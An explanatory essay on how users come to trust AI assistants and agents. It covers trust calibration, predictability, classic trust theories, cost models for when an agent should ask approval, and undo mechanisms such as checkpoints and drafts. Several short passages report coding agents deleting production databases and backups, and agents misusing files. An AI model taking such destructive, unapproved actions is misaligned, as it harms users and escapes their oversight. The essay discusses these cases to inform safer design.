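# How trust forms in early human-AI collaboration: predictability, reversible actions and shared mental models

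## What it means to trust an AI collaborator

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an AI system work together, with the system advising the person or acting for them. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, a developer accepts a block of generated code, or a manager lets a program answer routine email. Each of them has to decide how much to check. Checking catches the system's errors, but checking everything uses up most of the time the system could save. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have explained much of that decision in terms of trust.

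The decision is hardest at the beginning. Suppose Dana, a project manager, connects an AI assistant to her work email, calendar and files one morning. The assistant can search her messages, send replies, move meetings and edit or delete documents. By the end of the day it has done twenty small jobs and she has noticed no mistakes. That is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels, because an assistant that fails at random on one job in twenty would still complete all twenty correctly more than a third of the time, and Dana may have missed a mistake. Early trust is the trust she has during these first sessions, before the assistant has a track record. This period may last only days for a heavy user, but a month or two for someone who opens the assistant once a week.

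### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, and studies of AI still use the definition. Both conditions matter because a user who could verify every reply at a glance, or for whom nothing important depended on the replies, would not need to trust the assistant.

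Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behavior if circumstances permit. In this framework, trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior such as accepting an output or letting an action run unchecked. Since circumstances also affect behavior, reliance does not always match trust. An operator may trust a machine and still do the job by hand because switching the machine on takes too long.

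People can also rely on an AI they don't trust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who compared human-written and AI-generated explanations of electrical engineering. The students thought better of their teaching assistants than of AI, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask. Eight interviews cannot establish how common this is, and the researchers had only the students' own accounts of how they used AI. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that frequent use does not prove trust. Dana might tell a colleague that she distrusts the assistant, then click "yes" on every approval prompt (a request for permission before an action) because she is late and each prompt takes effort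 to read.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people seeking health information from chatbots, reports in its review of earlier work that experiments found a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how far people relied on an AI system but not how far they trusted it. Trust is a general impression, whereas people decide whether to rely on a system case by case.

Trust in an AI collaborator should match what the system can do, which Lee and See called calibrated trust. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust also has to be calibrated separately for each task. If the assistant summarizes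 email well and schedules badly, Dana needs high trust in its summaries and low trust in its scheduling. Moderate trust in both would be too low for the summaries and too high for the scheduling.

A person can get good results from an AI without calibrated trust. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time and Dana accepts everything, her results will be good even though she has not told right answers from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this objection to studies that count agreement with the AI as evidence of sound reliance. The paper reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A warning that lowers trust does not necessarily improve calibration either, since it may just drive people away from the system.

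### Performance, predictability and consistency

Suppose Dana's assistant sends 100 meeting invitations in a month, 20 of them to people in other time zones. It gets all 20 of those wrong and the other 80 right. A second assistant also gets 80 right, but its 20 errors are spread randomly across the invitations. Performance, meaning how often the output or action is right, is 80 percent for both. Dana can catch all of the first assistant's errors by checking the 20 invitations to other time zones. With the second, checking 20 would catch about four errors on average, and she would have to check all 100 to be sure of catching every one.

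The difference is predictability, or how well the user can foresee what a system will do and where it will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually compare AI systems by accuracy scores, which cannot distinguish a system that fails on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Ordinary users may not share this preference.

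Consistency is narrower and concerns whether the system does the same thing when someone repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from the share of successes *p*, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The time-zone assistant would score 1 because it fails on the same invitations every time. The rival would score 0.36 if it had an 80 percent chance of success on every invitation.

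A consistent system can still be unpredictable. If an assistant mishandled the same twenty invitations on every run, but nothing visible set them apart from the rest, Dana could not tell in advance which ones to check.

Researchers use these terms differently. Rabanser and colleagues call a system predictable if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds 80 percent of the time when it reports 80 percent confidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definition. An assistant that reported high confidence while getting time zones wrong would score badly on that measure, even though Dana could foresee its errors after a week of seeing them. Lee and See listed predictability, reliability and ability together under performance, which makes it hard to state the idea that predictability might matter more than performance.

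### From advising to acting

Much of the research on reliance concerns systems that give advice, but Dana's assistant is an AI agent, which answers questions and also uses tools to take actions. Ordinary subscribers can now buy one. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes an agent that works in the background while the user's laptop is closed. According to Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark can reply to and forward email, cancel meetings, rename or delete files, and run up to 15 tasks at once. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* also acts on a user's files and connected tools. In October, CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026) reported on a Google agent for offices that runs code and works with Slack and Microsoft 365.

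*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the underlying models are improving fast. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take to do the same tasks. In the original series, that length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's summary of the new results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth is still exponential, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls systems "jagged" when they manage some difficult tasks but fail at simpler ones. A new user like Dana therefore cannot assume, as she reasonably could with a human colleague, that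 an assistant that does something hard can also be trusted with easier tasks.

An agent also carries on when Dana ignores it, whereas ignored advice has no effect, so she is relying on the agent even when she isn't paying attention to it. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented failures and concluded that what a person can "know, see, stop, and undo" depends on how much the agent does between the points at which the person is involved. They contrast a journalist who could close the window when Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept declaring its love with a company founder who learned only afterwards that Replit's coding agent had deleted a production database. The founder's chance to intervene depended on how the agent was set up, which a better model would not by itself have changed.

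Google designed Spark to ask for confirmation before certain actions and to show the user a plan and a record of progress. Google also warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Users also have to learn when Spark will ask. In its launch announcement, Google listed adding calendar events among the high-stakes actions that Spark asks about first, but in its later introduction for Australian users, it suggests telling Spark to "go ahead and add" recommended events. Perhaps a standing instruction counts as consent, but a new user would probably have to try it to find out.

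### Mental models and three claims

By trying the assistant, Dana builds a mental model, a working picture of how it behaves that lets her predict it. "It is fine with summaries and hopeless with Singapore" is a crude mental model. A shared mental model exists when both partners hold sufficiently matching pictures of the task and of each other. The idea comes from research on human teams. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical trauma teams, whose specialists coordinate quickly because they share expectations about roles and protocols. The assistant's picture may be only stored text. For example, one of Google's suggested prompts has Spark read the user's last 50 emails, write a style guide from them, and apply it to every later draft. Such a guide captures how Dana writes but not her tolerance, meaning how much error,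 delay, interruption or unrequested action she will accept for a given kind of task.

Three claims about the early period need testing.

1. **Early trust rests on predictability more than on performance.** The claim has some initial plausibility, because twenty jobs are too few to estimate an error rate, while two botched invitations to Singapore may be enough to suggest a rule. It would be in trouble if new users preferred an erratic system to a steadier one that was right slightly less often.

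2. **Reversible actions speed trust up by making errors cheap.** A reversible action is one whose effects the user can undo at small cost after noticing the error in time. Lee and See's definition creates a difficulty here, since it makes vulnerability a condition of trust. If moving a meeting back costs Dana nothing, she can let the assistant move meetings without trusting it much. An undo button might therefore increase reliance and leave trust where it was.

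3. **People and AI systems gradually learn each other's preferences and tolerances.** This is really a pair of claims, and one half could be true without the other. Dana might learn the assistant's habits while it goes on interrupting her exactly as it did on Monday.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of these claims. Theory can explain why a claim should hold and where it should fail, but not how large an effect is. Controlled experiments are the cleanest way to isolate the effect of predictability, because they can vary it while holding performance fixed. However, they often differ from ordinary work. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. Tests of agents measure whether there is any regular behavior for a user to learn, but they usually involve no real user, so they cannot measure trust.

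Usage records come from real work and show reliance directly, such as when people stop reading prompts. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinize chatbot answers, notes that records of conversations reveal little about users' private beliefs or later decisions. Surveys can ask about those beliefs, though Pal and colleagues' results with students show the risk of inferring behavior from the answers. Incident reports document harms that researchers would not be allowed to cause in a laboratory. Because these reports cover only failures, they can't show how often failures occur, and Wang and colleagues found that they rarely give consistent information about what approval the agent needed or whether it was running in the background.

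## Theories of how trust in a machine begins

The idea that trust starts with predictability comes from research on couples. In *Trust in Close Relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) divided trust in a partner into predictability, dependability and faith, and proposed that they develop in that order. Muir, a human factors researcher, applied the sequence to machines in papers from 1987 and 1994. Later theorists dropped the fixed order, partly because people often have to trust a machine before they have seen it do anything.

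### Stages of trust, from couples to machines

In the couples theory, predictability concerns a partner's specific acts and grows from past experience of consistent behavior. The psychologists' questionnaire, hosted on PsyToolkit, measures it with statements such as "My partner behaves in a very consistent manner." Dependability concerns the partner's character. According to York University's scoring guide, it covers the qualities that justify confidence when one risks getting hurt, and one item is about whether the partner keeps promises. Faith is confidence that the partner will go on being caring, even though past behavior cannot guarantee it.

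Suppose someone's partner always calls when running late. After a few weeks, the person can predict the call. After many such acts, the person concludes that the partner is considerate, a judgment about character that covers more than phone calls. If the partner then takes a job abroad, nothing in their past resembles the new situation, so the person has to rely on faith to trust the partner.

The evidence for this order was thin because the psychologists surveyed established couples instead of following new ones. Forty years later, Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, called the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. Campbell and Camanto, in *The Development of Trust in Romantic Relationships*, compared 387 people in relationships of under six months with 460 in relationships of over five years. Those in the newer relationships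 reported slightly more trust. This is hard to reconcile with trust growing steadily, especially since couples who lose trust presumably separate more often, which should have raised the average among the longer relationships.

Campbell and Camanto suggest that the questionnaire measures how comfortable people are with their current vulnerability, and new couples have less to lose. The same could happen with an AI assistant. Dana might rate her trust at six out of seven in the first week, when the assistant only sorts newsletters, and give the same rating two months later, even though she now trusts it to send contracts to clients.

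Muir kept the three names and redefined them for machines. Jieun Lee explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) that predictability became the perceived consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation. This is narrower than foreseeing where a machine will fail. Dependability became how far an operator can rely on the machine as a whole, and faith became the expectation that it will also perform in situations its past behavior does not cover. Muir also borrowed the sociologist Barber's distinction between expecting the other party to be competent and expecting it to be responsible, which means putting one's interests first when duty requires it. Dana might find the assistant's bookings entirely predictable and still not know whether it favors its maker's own video-call service.

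According to Muir, Dana's trust on the first morning should depend on what she has seen the assistant do, and she should be slow to trust it with anything new. Some field evidence is consistent with this. Lee and See cite Zuboff's 1988 study, in which operators adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding, and finally on faith. But when Muir and Moray tested this sequence in 1996, they found the reverse order, with faith first.

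### Theories without fixed stages

Lee and See explained the reversal by treating the stages as kinds of information. Performance information covers what a machine does, including its record so far. Process information covers how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose information covers why its designers built it. A user can start with any of these. Muir and Moray's operators had a written description of what the automation was for, so they could trust its purpose before they had seen much of its performance.

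Users can also reason from one kind of information to another. If Dana knows that the assistant was designed to handle office calendars, she may infer that it has some method for dealing with time zones, and then that it will get Singapore's right. Her trust would then rest entirely on one fact about the assistant's purpose. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See expect trust with a single basis to be fragile. Under their theory, Dana's trust could therefore be high at a first encounter but collapse easily.

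One weakness of this account is that it fits almost any order of events, because a researcher can always say afterwards that users trusted whatever they had information about. A researcher could test it by giving one group of new users a description of the assistant's purpose and another a log of its last hundred tasks. If the account is right, early trust should depend on the description in the first group and on the log in the second. Lee and See also do not always count predictability as performance, since they list it under process when they classify a 1967 study.

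Users also learn less from the purpose of a general assistant than from the purpose of a machine with one job. In research that Lee and See cite, people thought a television set that carried only news had better content than one that carried everything. An assistant sold for every kind of office work has no such specialty.

In their 2015 review, Hoff and Bashir give more weight to the person and the situation. In Jieun Lee's summary of the review, dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, perceived risk, mood and the person's confidence in doing the job alone. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it exists before first use, from the product's reputation or experience with similar technology, and the rest changes as the person uses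 the system.

On this view, Dana's trust when she first opens the assistant depends entirely on her temperament, her workload and what she has heard about the product, so two project managers could start with very different levels of trust in the same assistant. Lee and See explain how such differences could last. Someone who starts with slightly more trust switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone who starts with slightly less does the job by hand and never sees the evidence that might have changed their mind.

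Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. They cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected 19 percent.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, also argue that disposition matters most before any information is available. In their theory, people who work together judge one another by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, aside from any profit motive, and integrity is holding to principles that this person accepts. Of the three, integrity should matter most early on, because people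 can learn about it from third parties and from observation. Benevolence takes longer to judge because the evidence comes from direct interaction.

Mayer and colleagues limited their theory to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, so it needs some adapting for software. Integrity is the easiest part to adapt. They judge integrity by consistent past actions, credible reports from others, and a match between words and deeds. Dana can check that match on the first morning by comparing the plan the assistant shows her with what it then does. Benevolence has no clear equivalent, except perhaps the intentions of the company that makes the assistant.

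Mayer and colleagues also object to equating predictability with trust. If a boss always "shoots the messenger", employees can predict the reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves. Likewise, if Dana knows that the assistant copies the whole team on every reply, she will not let it answer a message about someone's salary. Predictability can therefore lower trust. But knowing the habit still helps Dana, because she can answer that message herself and leave the other replies to the assistant.

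### Why predictable errors cost less

A calculation shows how valuable this kind of knowledge can be. Suppose two assistants each get 90 of 100 tasks right. Dana can check a task in one minute and always catches an error when she does, but she loses 20 minutes to each error she doesn't catch.

One assistant fails only on the ten meetings across time zones, so she spends 10 minutes checking those. The other assistant's errors are scattered, so she can either spend 100 minutes checking everything or check nothing and lose 200 minutes to errors. Checking a random half would take 50 minutes and miss about five errors, bringing the total time lost to about 150 minutes, which is still worse than checking everything.

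Now suppose a less accurate assistant gets 80 tasks right, but all 20 errors fall in one recognizable class of 20 tasks. Dana spends 20 minutes checking that class. This assistant makes twice as many errors as the one with scattered errors, but checking its work takes her a fifth as long.

Even a rough pattern helps. If Dana knew only that the ten errors fell somewhere among 40 meetings with people outside the company, she would check 40 tasks instead of 100. The time that errors take matters more. If an uncaught error wasted less than 10 minutes, she would do better not to check the scattered assistant at all. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to correct the errors she catches. If each correction takes more than eight minutes, correcting the less accurate assistant's ten extra errors takes longer than the checking it saves, and the scattered assistant becomes the better choice.

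All these savings assume that Dana already knows the pattern, but on the first morning she can't tell the time-zone assistant from the scattered one. Suppose the tasks arrive in random order and she needs to see three errors to recognize the rule. If she checks everything until then, she will check about 28 tasks on average. After that she checks only the seven remaining time-zone meetings, for a total of about 35 minutes. This is far less than 100 minutes, but predictability saves her no time on the first 28 tasks.

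She also finds the pattern early only because she checks. If she trusted the assistant from the start and let the first three errors through, she would lose 60 minutes before she learned the rule, even if each error was discovered promptly.

Lee and See describe a further obstacle with systems that carry out actions. When a system only provides information, a person can compare its reports with the facts without relying on them. When a system acts, a person has to let it act to see how it behaves. The user therefore has to rely on it to some extent before learning when to rely on it. Early trust can rest on predictability only after the user has seen some of the system's behavior or learned about it from someone else.

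### What can fill the gap at first use

Reputation is one way to learn from someone else. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated, and that gossip can affect trust in machines too. In one experiment they cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Reputation can therefore lead people to trust a machine more than its performance justifies. It may also be of little use in judging the task at hand. If a colleague in finance praises the assistant's spreadsheets, Dana has learned almost nothing about its scheduling.

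People can observe a machine's appearance and manner even sooner, but these are weaker evidence. In studies that Lee and See review, dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this," while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this." Neither wording makes the advice more likely to be right. Lee and See also warn that people may categorize a machine by its etiquette and then expect it to perform like others in that category. If the assistant writes like a competent colleague, Dana may expect it to handle time zones as well as one would.

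Users may also begin with something close to faith. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019), a theoretical paper without new data, links faith to familiarity with a machine and to knowing what it intends to do. Dana is new to the assistant, but she may have used the same company's other products for years, and a plan on the screen can show her what the assistant will do next. Couples may also start this way. According to Campbell and Camanto, Holmes's later version of the couples theory treats trust at the start of a relationship as a naive expression of hope. Such hope can backfire with machines. Lee and See report that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't.

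Telling users a machine's limits comes closest to making it predictable to them. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes information about a system's capabilities and limits as crucial to calibrating early trust. If the maker tells Dana at the outset that the assistant mishandles time zones, she can check the right ten meetings and spend 10 minutes instead of 35. A general warning that the assistant makes mistakes wouldn't save her any time, because she still wouldn't know which tasks to check. Knowing about a fault doesn't necessarily put people off. Lee and See cite work by Riley in which people relied on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

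The maker has to know the pattern, though, which is harder with an assistant that handles any kind of office work than with a machine that has one job. Dana also has to trust the maker to tell her the truth, and a maker that wants to sell the assistant has some reason to keep its list of limits short.

Dana could instead test the assistant herself by having it book a trial meeting on Singapore time with only herself invited. If it gets the hour wrong, she has lost a minute or two and has a first clue about which invitations to check. She needs hardly any trust to try this, because nothing important depends on the result. Lee and See mention people who similarly let a system perform worse for a while, knowingly, to learn how it behaves.

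## What an error costs when an action can be undone

A mistake in Dana's trial meeting does little harm because she can delete the meeting before anyone else sees it. If the assistant makes the same mistake in an invitation to a client in Singapore, she can still move the meeting, provided she notices before he rearranges his day around it. The claim that reversible actions build trust faster by making errors less harmful therefore depends on how often people notice errors in time. Decision theory, which compares choices by the value and probability of their outcomes, can help work out how much the ability to undo an action is worth and when an assistant should still ask first.

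### When a system should act, ask or wait

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out the basic reasoning using LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, with a classifier trained on about 1,000 earlier messages. It then waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

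As a made-up example on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1, suppose that filling in a wanted appointment and leaving alone a user who doesn't want one are both worth 1. Failing to help a user who wants an appointment is worth 0.6, and filling in an unwanted one is worth 0.2. Asking is a small nuisance either way, so it is worth 0.9. The program should then wait if the probability that the user wants help is below 25 percent, ask if it is between 25 and 87.5 percent, and act if it is above 87.5 percent.

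If an easy undo raises the value of an unwanted appointment from 0.2 to 0.8, the program should act at any probability above 50 percent. Horvitz uses a graph to show that the less harm a mistaken action does, the less certain the system has to be before acting. He also recommends keeping mistakes small. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the relevant week in the calendar instead of guessing.

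LookOut's users could hardly miss an unwanted appointment, because it opened on their screen and they had to save it. Users can't watch an agent that works while their laptop is closed, so a rule for agents also has to include the probability that the user notices an error.

### A rule for asking first

The rule below adds that probability, using invented numbers for illustration. It addresses a slightly different question from Horvitz's. Dana has already given the assistant a job, so the question here is whether the assistant will do it wrongly.

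- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if the error stands.
- *u* is the cost of undoing the error.
- *d* is the chance that Dana notices the error in time to undo it.
- *c* is the cost of asking her first.
- *a* is the chance that she catches the error when asked.

If the assistant acts without asking and makes an error, Dana loses *u* when she notices it in time and *L* when she doesn't. The average loss per error is therefore *R* = *d* × *u* + (1 − *d*) × *L*. For an irreversible action, noticing the error doesn't help, so *R* = *L*.

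The expected loss from acting without asking is *p* × *R*. If the assistant asks, Dana loses *c* every time, and the errors she fails to catch still go through, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *a*) × *R*. Asking gives the smaller expected loss when *p* × *a* × *R* is greater than *c*.

Suppose 5 percent of actions are wrong, an error that isn't undone wastes 200 minutes, undoing one takes 2 minutes, and answering an approval prompt takes half a minute. The table shows how many minutes prompting for approval saves per action, before subtracting the time spent answering.

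| Type of action | Average loss per error | Saved if Dana catches 70% of errors when asked | Saved if she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 200 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Undoable, she notices 90% of errors in time | 21.8 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Undoable, she notices 99% of errors in time | 3.98 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

If Dana reads prompts carefully enough to catch 70 percent of errors, the assistant should ask before an irreversible action. It should also ask before an action that can be undone if she notices 90 percent of errors in time, because asking saves 0.76 minutes and takes 0.5. If she notices 99 percent, or anything above about 94 percent, it should go ahead without asking.

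Almost all of the remaining loss comes from errors that Dana misses. When she notices 90 percent of errors, undoing them accounts for only 1.8 of the 21.8 minutes. Asking would still be worthwhile if undo were instant, so the assistant's maker would do better to make errors easier to spot than to speed up undo.

If Dana stops reading prompts carefully and catches only 30 percent of errors, asking her is no longer worthwhile for the action that can be undone, where she notices 90 percent of errors afterward. The action is no safer than before, but the prompts are less useful. Usage records, covered later, give some idea of how often people approve actions without reading the prompts.

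*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) follows a common rule of thumb that irreversible actions always warrant approval and reversible ones generally do not, although it also tells designers to consider factors such as cost and novelty. By the numbers above, some reversible actions need approval and some irreversible ones don't. For example, Dana can't recall a clumsy thank-you note, but if it would cause her only ten minutes of embarrassment, asking her first saves 0.35 minutes and takes half a minute, so it isn't worthwhile.

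Whether the assistant should ask Dana also depends on how much of a burden the interruption is to her. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a robot that has to diagnose its own failures. With the paper's example penalties, a robot whose diagnoses are right 40 percent of the time should ask, and one that is right 80 percent of the time should act. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 6 lowers the accuracy needed to act from 82 to 24 percent, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. By the same reasoning, Dana's assistant should interrupt her less in a week with a deadline.

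An agent can also look for the answer itself. If the client's time zone is in an old email signature, the assistant can find it there without asking Dana. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search before it asks. In one worked example, the best policy is to ask at once when a question costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it costs 8, and after six when it costs 60.

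### How soon the assistant can act alone

On the first morning, Dana has to estimate the error rate from the assistant's record. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, meaning she considers every error rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After *n* actions without an error, she estimates that the chance of the next action being wrong is 1/(*n* + 2).

With the other numbers unchanged and Dana catching 70 percent of errors when asked, acting alone becomes the better choice after 279 error-free runs if the action is irreversible. At twenty such actions a day, the assistant would have to keep asking for about fourteen days. If she can undo the action and notices 90 percent of errors in time, it takes 29 runs, and the assistant would keep asking into the second day. If she notices 99 percent, it takes only 4 runs, which is part of the first morning.

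A uniform prior is pessimistic because it starts Dana's estimate of the agent's error rate at 50 percent. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting from the agent's benchmark results and updating the estimate after each success or failure. If those results counted as 18 error-free runs, Dana's first estimate would be 5 percent and she would need 18 fewer runs of her own. She would still need 261 runs for the irreversible action, but the agent would not have to ask, even at the start, before taking the action whose errors she almost always notices.

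This calculation supports the second claim for reliance, but less so for trust. After four error-free runs, Dana estimates the error rate at one in six, whether or not she can undo the action. Her trust may still grow faster with undo, because an assistant that acts more often builds up a record sooner, but only if she looks at what it did. The experiments described later examine whether people respond to irreversible actions in line with the rule.

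The count is also correct only if every error is detected. If 30 percent are never detected, the irreversible action needs about 400 runs instead of 279.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that evidence about a system may no longer apply when its model, prompts or tools change. An update in the second week could put Dana back near the start of a 279-run count. With reversible actions, she would have only four runs to repeat, so it would be easier to recover from an update.

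### Rollback, compensation and partial recovery

So far, undoing has meant spending two minutes restoring everything to its earlier state. This is true rollback, and having an undo button does not guarantee it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the user must have the authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting the private trial meeting meets all three, but an activity log that records every edit may meet only the first.

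Compensation means taking a further action to offset the error. If the assistant emails a client the wrong price, Dana can send a correction, but the client has still read the first message. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to the "saga" pattern, which database researchers described in 1987. In a saga, each step of a long process has a matching step that compensates for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that plans compensating actions for an AI workflow in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails. An assistant that had booked a flight, reserved a hotel and messaged the client would first correct the message, then cancel the hotel and finally the flight.

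Compensation often takes longer than rollback. If correcting an error took Dana 30 minutes instead of 2, having the assistant ask first would save her 1.1 minutes per action, even if she noticed 99 percent of errors in time. The assistant would again need her approval for an action it could safely take alone under true rollback.

Partial recovery restores only some of what changed. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that undo their file edits but don't restore the state of the programs they have started. A program may then keep running as if the edits were still there.

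It can be hard to tell which kind of undo applies to an action. Waghmare and Sufi collected 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 change something, and their draft labels classed 115 of those as irreversible. When Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change. These ratings are weak evidence about the right labels because they come from one reviewer, who helped write the paper. Still, if the people who devised the categories have trouble applying them, new users are unlikely to manage it from the name of a button.

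### How undo works in practice

Some forms of undo work by postponing the action. Gmail can't recall a message once it is sent, as the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains, so it holds each message briefly and cancels it if the user clicks "Undo". The user can set the delay to 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Thirty seconds may be enough for someone who spots the wrong recipient just after clicking "Send", but it is little help if an assistant sends the message while the user is in a meeting.

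A draft postpones an action until the user approves it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a filesystem that treats all of an agent's file changes as drafts. It stores the changed files separately and shows the agent the new versions, leaving the originals unchanged. At the end, the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own work. The agent also needs the user's permission to read files in sensitive places, because reading a password can't be undone.

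A trash folder delays permanent deletion by hiding an item from normal view and keeping its data until a deadline. The same kind of delay can protect a company's data. In April 2026, a coding agent at the startup PocketOS wiped the live database with a single call, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The call also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway, the company's cloud host, had recovered the data, apparently in full, and was extending its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours.

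Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves a copy of the current state, called a checkpoint, before each of the user's prompts. The user can later pick a prompt from a list and restore the files, the conversation or both. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's checkpoints about 30 days after saving the last one.

Agents can also use checkpoints to correct themselves. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) let a stuck agent choose an earlier point in its work, restore its files and conversation to that point, and continue with a note about what had gone wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. The researchers also gave the agent another chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the same state. It finished 30 percent of them with rewinding and 8 percent without.

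Restoring the original can work better than repairing the damage. In one case, an agent had to preserve six deliberately faulty image files but overwrote them by running a program with the wrong setting. When it couldn't rewind, it made new faulty files that behaved like the old ones but had different contents, and it failed the task. When it could rewind, it recovered the originals and ran the program correctly.

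The gains depended on restoring everything together. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the conversation but left the files changed, success fell to 43.9 percent, well below the rate with no rewinding. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an agent returns to an earlier state but keeps notes about changes that no longer exist. In both cases the agent relies on false information about its surroundings, so a partial undo can be worse than none.

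### Errors that undo does not reach

Undo can help only after someone notices the error, and several of the tests with encouraging results made errors easy to notice. After each attempt in the AgentRewind tests, an automatic checker sent the agent feedback on which requirement it had failed, but Dana's assistant gets no such feedback when it books a meeting for the wrong hour.

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that showed whether and when users noticed the harm, 83 percent noticed immediately, 10 percent later and 8 percent never. Under the rule above, the assistant would still ask at 83 percent, because asking would save about 1.2 minutes. The true share noticing immediately is probably lower, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed. Noticing also didn't guarantee recovery. Where the outcome was known, 31 percent of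 cases were easy to recover from and 40 percent involved permanent loss, although people may be more likely to report serious losses than minor ones.

Showing the changes an agent made helps only if someone recognizes the errors among them. Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden harmful effect, such as deleting source code. The agent saw a list of changes after each command and could reverse them. It undid the damage in 8 tasks, but in the other 3 it took the changes for a normal part of the job. YoloFS still held those changes for the user's review, which helps only if the user recognizes the damage that the agent missed. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, where unexpected changes stand out.

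An error may also harm other people in ways Dana doesn't consider. She can fix a wrong calendar entry in two minutes, but a client who waited an hour on an empty call has still lost that hour. An assistant that considers only its user's time will therefore act too freely. Counting the client's hour as part of the loss corrects this in principle, although the assistant may have no way of knowing about it. Disclosing private information is worse, because people who have read an email about someone's salary still know the salary after the email is deleted.

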